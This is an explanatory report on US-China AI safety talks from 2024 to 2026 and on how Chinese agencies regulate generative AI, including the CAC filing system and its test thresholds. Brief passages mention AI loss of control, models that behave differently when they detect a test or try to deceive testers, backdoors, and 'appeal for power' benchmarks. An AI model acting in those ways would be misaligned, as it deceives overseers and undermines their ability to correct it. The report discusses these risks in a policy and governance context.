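# Realistic Chinese AI policy and the obstacles to a US-China agreement on AI safety

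## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and compete for the lead. Officials in both countries also worry about dangers that can cross borders, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or a system that its own operators can no longer stop. Since 2024 the two governments have talked intermittently about limiting those dangers while continuing to compete. The talks have produced only a few short statements, two pledges about human control of military decisions (one of which only the American side has described), and a plan for a communication line to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The two countries have no treaty on AI, and nothing they have agreed to restricts what companies in either country may build.

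### The basic concepts

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in early 2025 would be unremarkable now. This makes the term awkward to use in law, because drafters have to pick a threshold and keep updating it.

A model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer tunes during training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and cannot recall them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw a dangerous model.

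Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or, more roughly, in chips. Governments care about it because it is physical. Advanced chips are expensive, few factories can make them, and officials can license their sale.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A program that misbehaves until somebody switches it off has caused an accident, possibly a serious one, but its operators still had control.

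Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. In nuclear arms control, inspectors could count missiles and satellites could photograph silos. An AI training run, by contrast, looks much like other work in a data center and produces a file that anyone with access can copy.

### Who leads, and in what

American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the American frontier by some months. The exact lag depends on the test used, because it is usually measured as the time a Chinese model took to match a score that an American model reached first. This method also covers only models that outsiders can use, and the leading American labs have stronger ones that they have not released. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the United States, spoke in November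 of the American labs' "substantial lead", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), but he gave no figure.

The gap is probably wider in chips. Bessent also said that Chinese efforts to build a domestic supply were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but he is a party to the dispute and was giving an impression. The Hong Kong commentary *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (HK01, 2026) cites a more useful estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American chips will still supply about 65% of China's AI compute at the end of 2027, and that nearly half of that portion will be capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. On those numbers, roughly 30% of all the compute available to Chinese developers would be in foreign data centers. The US Commerce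 Department moved to restrict such rentals on 16 November, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under license is the H200, and according to Bessent they order few of them.

The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to them, while Chinese developers publish the weights of many of theirs. This affects which promises each government could keep. To enforce a promise about frontier models, American officials would have to deal with only a handful of companies, each in control of its own systems. Chinese officials could make a similar promise about future models, but they could do little about copies people have already downloaded.

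### From Geneva to Washington, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The May 2026 article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats the Lima pledge as a result of the Geneva talks and notes that the two sides had not formally discussed AI risks since.

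That gap of two years began to close when President Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between the two governments, but it gave no agenda. Bessent described a narrower and more specific goal. He wanted talks on "AI protocols" that would keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* also reports that he thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks.

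On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). They mainly discussed trade, but China's commerce ministry said afterwards that the two teams had also held their "first dialogue" on AI during this round of trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. In a later statement, carried in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the ministry said He and Bessent would establish the AI Dialogue in their capacity as leaders of the trade talks.

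The officials who argue about tariffs and rare earths also run the talks on AI safety. This helps because both men have direct access to their presidents and meet often. But a trade dispute can also take time away from AI or worsen the mood for discussing it. When He, Bessent and Greer spoke by video on 6 November, Xinhua's official account, *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026), recorded China's "solemn concern" over new American economic restrictions and did not mention AI.

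### Two versions of the September outcome

Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September, and each government then published its own account of the results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version in English.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
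|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or "SI" | "Artificial intelligence", or "AI" |
| Dialogue | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" | A dialogue to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

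The two texts match closely and conflict only on what to call the technology. That is some progress, since the two governments had barely spoken about the subject for two years. According to the White House, the two sides had agreed on the name "super intelligence", and Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry responded that it "respects the US side's wording". The reply politely avoided adopting the term, and Chinese statements still use "AI".

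The disagreement does no harm as long as both governments mean the same thing, as they currently seem to. The Trump administration uses "SI" for AI in general. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, and an official who read the word that way could conclude that the channel does not cover an incident with an ordinary model. Anyone drafting a binding text would have to settle the definition first.

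Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be for the channel to be used, and what each side would tell the other. Two months later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* still called the channel's scope and operation unclear. It said the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, which is weaker wording than either government had used in September.

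On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said that the United Nations should have the central role in that governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent listed more practical subjects that the talks might cover: autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

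### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Nine days before the presidents met again, two members of Trump's cabinet gave different impressions of how far the talks had come. Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to a report on the speech, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that conversations had taken place "at a technical level" but that he had nothing to announce. He called the matter "still a work in progress", according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The two accounts can both be true, because Bessent was describing what he expected from the meeting, while Rubio was describing the state of the talks at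 the time.

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." He called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements.

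The Chinese account is much less detailed. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech analysis, points out that the Chinese readout contains no specific limit on military systems. It also raises the question of whether Bessent's version would require one approval for a whole operation or a commander's confirmation of each strike. Until a Chinese official repeats the military pledge in public, it is safer to treat it as an American description of a conversation.

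The presidents disagreed about regulation in general, even in tone. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

### Did the AI Dialogue meet in November?

Both governments had promised another round of the AI Dialogue in November. There is no good public evidence that it took place as a separate meeting.

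UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report of 21 November, said that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and that preparations were under way inside the trade mechanism. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month, so its author did not think the Shenzhen summit had replaced it. News coverage in English and Chinese up to 5 December appears to contain no report of the session, its participants or its results.

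This silence is notable because the two governments do not keep all their working meetings quiet. ABC Color's *China y EEUU celebran en Pekín la primera reunión de su grupo* (2026) reports that the agriculture working group, which came out of the same September talks, met in Beijing in late November, and that the Chinese commerce ministry promptly issued a statement about it. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) gives the dates and subjects of two meetings between military officials, in Washington on 2–3 November and in Shanghai on 18–20 November. The most likely explanation is that the AI round was delayed. Technical staff may instead have met quietly, or the American side may have decided to count Shenzhen as the promised meeting.

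The next chance to clear this up is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Rubio has said he expects AI to come up there. Trade will also take up time on the agenda, because the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### Four kinds of commitment

The commitments the United States and China have made on AI are clearer if one asks what each agreement requires a government to do, and whether the other government could tell if it didn't comply. Headlines about an "agreement on AI" can misleadingly suggest something like arms control.

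The lightest commitment is to talk. It requires a government to send officials to a meeting, and everyone can see if they don't attend. The Geneva session, the decision in Beijing to start a dialogue, and the AI Dialogue itself are all commitments of this kind. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would be one too, at least while each side chooses what to share.

A commitment to notify requires more of a government, which must pass on news that may embarrass it or expose a weakness. The incident channel is the only example, and the two sides have agreed to create it but have not yet published any rules for its use. Moving from an agreement to its details can be slow, as a related military project shows. According to a South China Morning Post report relayed by The Korea Times, the two governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their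 armed forces but were still finalizing it in November, and progress had been slow amid differing views inside the US administration.

The Lima pledge on nuclear weapons is a promise of restraint that each side must take on the other's word. It is narrow, and Chinese scholars treat it as settled enough to build on. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, for example, has proposed extending it to other nuclear powers. The Shenzhen pledge would cover far more military activity, but Bessent's account is the only source for it.

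The most demanding commitment is to accept limits that the other side can verify through inspections, shared records or technical monitoring. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor even the Shenzhen pledge, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes, and they have not defined a "major" military operation.

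## Who makes AI policy in China and what they weigh

A Chinese promise on AI is useful only if some institution in Beijing has the power and a reason to carry it out. No Chinese agency has overall responsibility for the risks of frontier models. Roughly ten bodies each handle part of the subject and report to different members of the leadership. The officials who meet American negotiators often cannot give orders to the agencies that would have to act.

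### Finding the owner of a proposal

The quickest way to find out who handles a subject is to look at who signed the rules on it. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and public AI services, issued a regulation on AI companions with four other agencies, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The agency listed first on a regulation normally leads, and the others have interests that any later change would have to accommodate.

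Non-binding guidance can also be traced to the institutions and experts behind it. In September 2025 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, and the country's computer emergency response center published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and countermeasures. Both bodies work under the CAC. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that the framework's acknowledgments also name leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. A proposal that matches something in the framework probably has a regulator's support, and experts have probably already worked on it.

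A diplomat's speech is weaker evidence. It shows the government is willing to discuss a subject abroad, but if no regulator has published anything on it, there may be no official in China whose job is to act on it.

### The agencies and the leaders above them

The table follows the division of powers in Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a guide to the institutions on both sides of the talks.

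| Body | Powers that matter for AI | Senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Online content, algorithms and data; clears public generative AI services | Zhuang Rongwen, its director; Cai Qi above him |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy and technical standards | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, data centers, chip supply | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, with He Lifeng influential |
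| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation policy | Ding Xuexiang |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls and trade measures | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | China's position in international talks | Wang Yi, foreign minister |
| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Intelligence, cybercrime, protection of critical networks | Chen Yixin, state security minister |
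| People's Liberation Army | Military uses of AI | Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission |

Cai Qi is the least known of these men abroad and may be the most important for AI safety. He ranks fifth on the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, and is Xi's chief of staff. He also holds a position in the Party commission that supervises the CAC, so a warning from the regulator can reach Xi quickly. He does not oversee industrial planning. Zhuang, who runs the CAC day to day, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why Chinese AI regulation focuses so heavily on the content models generate.

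Ding Xuexiang, who ranks just below Cai, oversees economic planning, public finance and science. He can steer state money toward AI and semiconductors but does not command the security services. Zhang Guoqing has influence over computing infrastructure and the rules on buying foreign AI chips for state systems.

He Lifeng, who leads China's side of the AI Dialogue, sits on the Politburo but not its Standing Committee. He also oversees finance and domestic commerce, and Asia Society credits him with lasting influence inside the NDRC through officials close to him. He can bargain over tariffs and export licenses with some confidence that the commerce ministry will follow, but the CAC, the intelligence service and the army answer to other people.

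The army has its own channel for tracking commercial AI. Since 2018, its "rapid response groups" in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen have looked for civilian technology with military uses and reported their findings to their superiors. No civilian ministry can bind the army, so the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military operations will change how Chinese forces work only if the Central Military Commission orders it.

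Asia Society describes this fragmentation as deliberate. Since the 2022 Party congress, Xi has balanced senior leaders' portfolios instead of putting one of them in charge of all AI policy, and agencies with overlapping duties check each other. This protects Xi's position, but only he can settle a dispute between, say, the planners and the security services, and his decision depends heavily on who explains frontier AI to him.

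### Why the negotiators cannot bind the others

The foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation at the Geneva talks in 2024. It can set out principles, agree on wording and defend China's position at the United Nations. But it lacks the technical staff, the rank and the budget to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the army. It could not make Alibaba hand over a model for testing or make the Ministry of State Security tell the Americans about a cyber incident.

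Moving the talks to He Lifeng has given them a more senior leader but has not solved this problem. The commerce ministry has real tools, especially export controls, but the NDRC can step in when a case involves strategic technology or national security. The foreign ministry also remains involved in the wider relationship. For instance, Wang Yi spoke to Rubio on 11 November to prepare the leaders' meetings, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

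A promise that needs action from the CAC or the security ministries therefore has to go up to Xi or a Party commission and back down to the agency concerned. This can be slow, and He may have to leave the talks without an answer. But once an order comes from the top, the agencies have good reason to obey it. An American could gauge how serious an offer is by asking whether officials from the CAC or the public security ministry will attend the next meeting.

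### Experts without authority

In China, the people who can test frontier models mostly work outside the agencies that can stop a company from launching one. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds a version of it in Washington too.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution, is probably the strongest technically. It trains large models itself, so its engineers understand how they work, and it runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares models on hundreds of tests. Its director, Zhou Bowen, presented a plan at the 2026 World AI Conference for testing models and agents throughout their development. But *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand early access to models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or other developers, or that its results automatically affect regulatory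 approval. The laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it would evaluate.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, is closer to the government and helps write standards. Its safety benchmark covers subjects such as a model's "appeal for power", but the results for the first quarter of 2025 concerned only hallucination, models' tendency to make things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

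Tsinghua University in Beijing supplies much of the policy advice. Xue Lan, the founding dean of its Institute for AI International Governance, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. The foreign ministry relies heavily on the institute. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has worked with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Such contacts continued during the gap in official talks after Geneva.

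Several of these institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. The network represents China in safety exchanges but doesn't regulate companies or test models itself. Its influence comes from the people involved, who include Xue, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its nearest American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a government agency with its own testers, so the two would make awkward partners. One CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has also been on the American export blacklist since 2025.

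In the exchange of testing methods that Bessent hopes for, the Chinese experts would be separate from the officials who could make commitments. Shanghai AI Laboratory could explain its tests, and CnAISDA could assemble the experts. The CAC would have to make Chinese companies use any agreed test, and He Lifeng's team would sign the agreement. An exchange among experts alone could still have scientific value, but it would not commit any Chinese developer to anything.

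### What the leadership wants from AI

Xi gave his fullest public account of AI on 17 July 2026, in a speech that opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English version (Xi 2026, *Full text*), he made four "observations", in this order: openness and innovation, security, respect for different cultures, and global governance. He called AI a "new engine of world economic growth" and linked it to the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets economic and social goals for 2026 to 2030.

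The main program is "AI Plus", a campaign to use AI throughout the economy. Chan, who testified to a US House committee in April, argued that Chinese policymakers aim to spread useful AI through factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, not to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most human intellectual work. This priority makes them less likely than some American executives to believe that the first country to reach a certain capability wins everything. It also makes them reluctant to accept limits that would hold back ordinary applications.

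Local officials have even less reason to want such limits. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge regional leaders on job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A mayor who delays a promising AI company for safety reasons risks doing worse on jobs, growth, and innovation, and does better on stability only if the danger is visible locally.

China pursues self-reliance in chips partly in response to American pressure. After the United States sanctioned the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in 2018, Xi told scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) describes a continuing incentive to build a fully domestic supply chain. Chinese planners would oppose a safety proposal that required foreign chips or gave Washington a reason to withhold them,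 whatever the proposal's merits.

Job losses, however, give the Party a reason for caution. The 2025 safety framework warns that AI could sharply reduce demand for traditional labor. Samm Sacks, who specializes in Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, writes that protests by taxi drivers in Wuhan against Baidu's driverless cars caught the leadership's attention, and that courts around the country have ruled in favor of people who lost their jobs to AI. Because the Party depends on social stability, it may slow particular uses of AI even while promoting the technology in general.

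Political security is the priority least open to negotiation. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in the CAC's magazine. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) gives an official English summary. Chen warned that hostile forces could use generated text, images and fake accounts to spread political rumors, which he called a direct threat to "political, institutional and ideological security". He also warned of AI-assisted hacking, foreign espionage and data leaks through foreign AI products. He called for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks, and laws covering AI from research to use. His need to call for these measures suggests that his ministry cannot create them alone.

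Chen also asked for more research on chips and complained about foreign technology restrictions. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concludes that he sees AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological independence and rivalry with other states. The minister could therefore support an exchange about AI-assisted cyberattacks but resist one that revealed weaknesses in Chinese networks to foreigners.

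These goals have no fixed ranking. *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen, 2026), an April article in the Party journal Qiushi, cited the official principle of coordinating development and security during the new plan. Each agency can stress whichever of the two suits it. Sheehan and Singer judged in late 2025 that development still outweighed risk in both rhetoric and practice.

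### The United Nations and the new organization in Shanghai

China wants to be seen as a leader in AI governance, particularly by developing countries, and prefers to pursue that role in bodies where the United States cannot set the terms. In his speech, Xi praised "true multilateralism" and the role of the United Nations. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July.

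Ten days later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Graylin and colleagues report that its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended.

WAICO's early work focuses much more on access to AI than on controlling dangerous models. At the conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centers with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Graylin, a contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, thinks China does intend to compete with Western-led institutions, but that the programs could fit well with the UN's plans. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy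 Trivium China, commenting in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls the organization a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get poorer countries to use Chinese technology. She doubts it will gain much influence unless a broader range of countries joins.

Some Chinese scholars state the commercial aim openly. Di, in *China’s AI Strategy*, recommends subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI.

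China's preference for multilateral bodies would mostly affect how an agreement with Washington is presented. China has accepted bilateral talks and does not need WAICO's consent for them. Beijing will probably still resist any text that looks like two great powers writing rules for everyone else, and it may want to report results to the UN. American negotiators could easily accept a sentence about the UN's role, but would find it much harder to join or endorse WAICO.

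### Is the concern about catastrophic risk genuine?

Observers who think Beijing's concern is real can point to statements by top leaders. Premier Li Qiang warned in June that humanity could risk "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), a machine-written summary. A month later Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina, says this was his first known reference to loss of control of AI specifically. In 2025, AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI, reported that Ding Xuexiang had already compared unchecked AI competition to a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect.

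Documents written for officials and engineers at home deserve more weight than speeches to foreign guests, which are easy to make. One such document is the 2025 safety framework, whose contributors discuss weapons knowledge in models, loss of human control and emergency "circuit breakers". Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly meant for Chinese institutions, because TC260 published it during China's Cybersecurity Week instead of waiting for the UN meetings a week later, and because the previous version had led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. Sacks describes a further report from September 2026, linked to the CAC, which covers risks up to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence and recommends testing before release.

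Leading Chinese scientists have also taken up the issue. In April, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua, joined Western colleagues in London in signing a statement on AI-enabled attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports the signatories' warning that groups with limited skills might master some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. These scientists hold no government power themselves but have access to officials who do.

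Skeptics reply that the word "safety" misleads foreigners. The Chinese term *anquan* covers both safety and security, and "controllable" can refer to political control or to independence from foreign technology. Control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that safety in practice meant security and control of information, while AI companies treated it as compliance and paid little attention to loss of control. In the same collection by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo is more optimistic, seeing a major change in Chinese thinking since 2025. They probably differ partly because they met different people, since Graylin describes regulators and companies while Triolo concentrates on the safety institutes.

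Beijing also has diplomatic reasons to talk about safety. A participant in the Biden administration's efforts told ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing showed no interest at first, but changed its approach after realizing that other countries expected the US and China to lead and that talking had little downside. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, notes in DigiChina that Chinese leaders began to stress the risks of the models themselves as those models approached the frontier and needed foreign trust. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith unless Washington keeps up maximum pressure through export controls.

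China's reaction to American calls for a slowdown in September fits either reading. The foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering", and a China Daily editorial accused three American AI leaders of a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed coordination among companies and democracies, so Beijing was rejecting a plan that left China out. On the Trivium China Podcast, Schaefer argued that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out that Trump also opposed a slowdown.

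The evidence best supports a mixture of motives. Sheehan and Singer observe that a party that wants to control everything important has its own reasons to fear a machine that nobody controls. That fear can be sincere and still lead to more censorship, more surveillance of developers and less openness toward foreigners. McGuire's prediction of bad faith is harder to reconcile with the work that Chinese agencies have done for a domestic audience. But that work does not prove that Beijing would give up any economic advantage to reduce a catastrophic risk.

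The burdens that Chinese regulators put on companies are a better guide to their concerns than speeches. Sacks found that the CAC's rules on AI companions, which respond partly to fears of self-harm and suicide, worried developers enough that some withdrew their products from app stores. In July, by contrast, Lu still described the requirements on general-purpose models as modest. If a regulator delayed a leading Chinese company's model because it failed a loss-of-control test, that would be much stronger evidence of concern than a speech.

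## What Chinese rules already require of AI developers

Since August 2023, companies have needed clearance from the CAC to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. This requirement is a real barrier, but it mostly concerns what the chatbot writes. Loss of control, deception and other frontier risks are covered in TC260's frameworks and guides, which companies can ignore without breaking the law.

### One company's path through the filing system

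The duty to file a generative AI service comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that a company's duties depend mainly on whether it offers such a service to ordinary users in mainland China. For example, if a Hangzhou company trains a language model that it wants to offer as a free app, the filing system does not apply while only its own engineers use the model.

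Companies that offer the public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilizing people must complete a security assessment and register the service's algorithm. This test comes from older rules for online platforms, but regulators also apply it to general-purpose chatbots, so their developers must file before launch.

It starts with the security assessment, which it can do itself or give to an outside firm. The checklist is a TC260 document from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it in November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so in theory the company could ignore it. In practice the officials who review filings work from it. These are the main numbers in the 2024 text:

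| What the company checks | Minimum result |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Reject it if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful |
| The assembled training data, by hand | 4,000 random samples, at least 96% acceptable |
| The assembled training data, by software | 10% of the data, at least 98% acceptable |
| List of blocked keywords | 10,000 entries |
| General test questions | A bank of 2,000; of at least 1,000 drawn at random, 90% of answers acceptable |
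| Questions the chatbot should refuse | A bank of 500; it refuses at least 95% of a sample |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | A bank of 500; it refuses no more than 5% of a sample |

The company must also be able to show where its training data came from. The Interim Measures require it to use lawful sources, have a legal basis for using personal information, and give the people who label the data clear written rules.

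The test questions cover 31 risks in five groups. The most attention goes to content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or split the country. Discrimination comes next, followed by commercial offenses such as leaking trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccuracy in services where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medical advice.

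A chatbot would also fail if it refused every question about Chinese politics or history to avoid trouble. The 500 questions it should answer test for this, and cover subjects such as China's political system, culture and historical figures. The company therefore has to train its model to give an approved kind of answer, which is harder than blocking a topic.

The company then sends its assessment report, labeling rules, keyword list and test questions to the CAC's provincial office, in this case Zhejiang's. Officials there read the documents, question the chatbot and can require the company to fix problems. If they are satisfied, they send the file to the CAC in Beijing for the final decision. Another company that builds an app on the approved model only has to register the app with the provincial office.

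The company also has to prepare its labels before launch. Since September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated content with a notice that users can see or hear, and with information hidden in the file that identifies the provider. A user can ask for a copy without the notice, but the company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

After launch, if the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or adjust the model, and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against people who use the service to break the law, handle complaints, and protect what users type into the app. When regulators inspect, it must explain the origin, size and type of its training data and how its algorithm works.

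The government has shown it will make companies wait to release AI products. In 2023, Chinese developers held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished the Interim Measures, and several major products came out after the measures took effect, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

### What the assessment misses

A reviewer would have to give a model tools and a task, and watch what it does, to find out whether it can break into a computer network or behaves differently when it detects a test. Asking it questions would not be enough. None of the 31 risks in the 2024 text is about hacking ability, help with biological weapons, or a model's attempts to deceive its testers.

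The pass marks also suit content control better than catastrophic risk. A chatbot can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 general test questions and still pass. A regulator can tolerate that error rate for rude or politically awkward remarks and have the company fix the errors later. But a model that gave real help to one in ten people who asked how to make a pathogen would be extremely dangerous.

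Another weakness is that the company files when it is ready to launch, after it has trained the model and perhaps used it internally for months. Zhao points out that the Interim Measures also cover training, since regulators can inspect data, labeling and algorithms. But Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators a continuing role inside frontier labs while they develop models, and the Measures do not provide for this. Zhao also notes that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public.

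Officials admit some of these gaps. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support center, said in September that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state radio site 央广网.

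These gaps could cause misunderstandings in the talks with Washington. A Chinese negotiator could truthfully say that all public chatbots in China undergo a government security assessment, but an American would be wrong to conclude that the CAC tests them for dangerous capabilities.

### Binding law and guidance

A useful test of a Chinese AI document is whether officials can punish a company for breaching it. Simply counting documents makes it easy to overestimate how much China regulates AI.

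| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Public generative AI services |
| Labeling rules (2025) | Binding | Marking AI-generated content |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law (in force January 2026) | Law, but with no detailed duties for companies | State support for AI, ethics, risk monitoring |
| Rules on AI companions (April 2026) | Binding | Chatbots that act as friends or partners |
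| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Ministry policy | Detecting and stopping improper agent behavior |
| TC260 practice guides | Guidance | Agents, emergency response |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | AI risks in general |

The Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking text in the table but requires the least of companies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes its AI clause as mainly a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for developers and does not address specific dangers such as AI-assisted hacking. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* sees more value in the clause because it gives regulators a legal basis for later rules on AI. Both can be right, since the clause would not help officials stop a dangerous model today but would make a future regulation easier to justify. China has no general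 AI law that could provide that justification instead.

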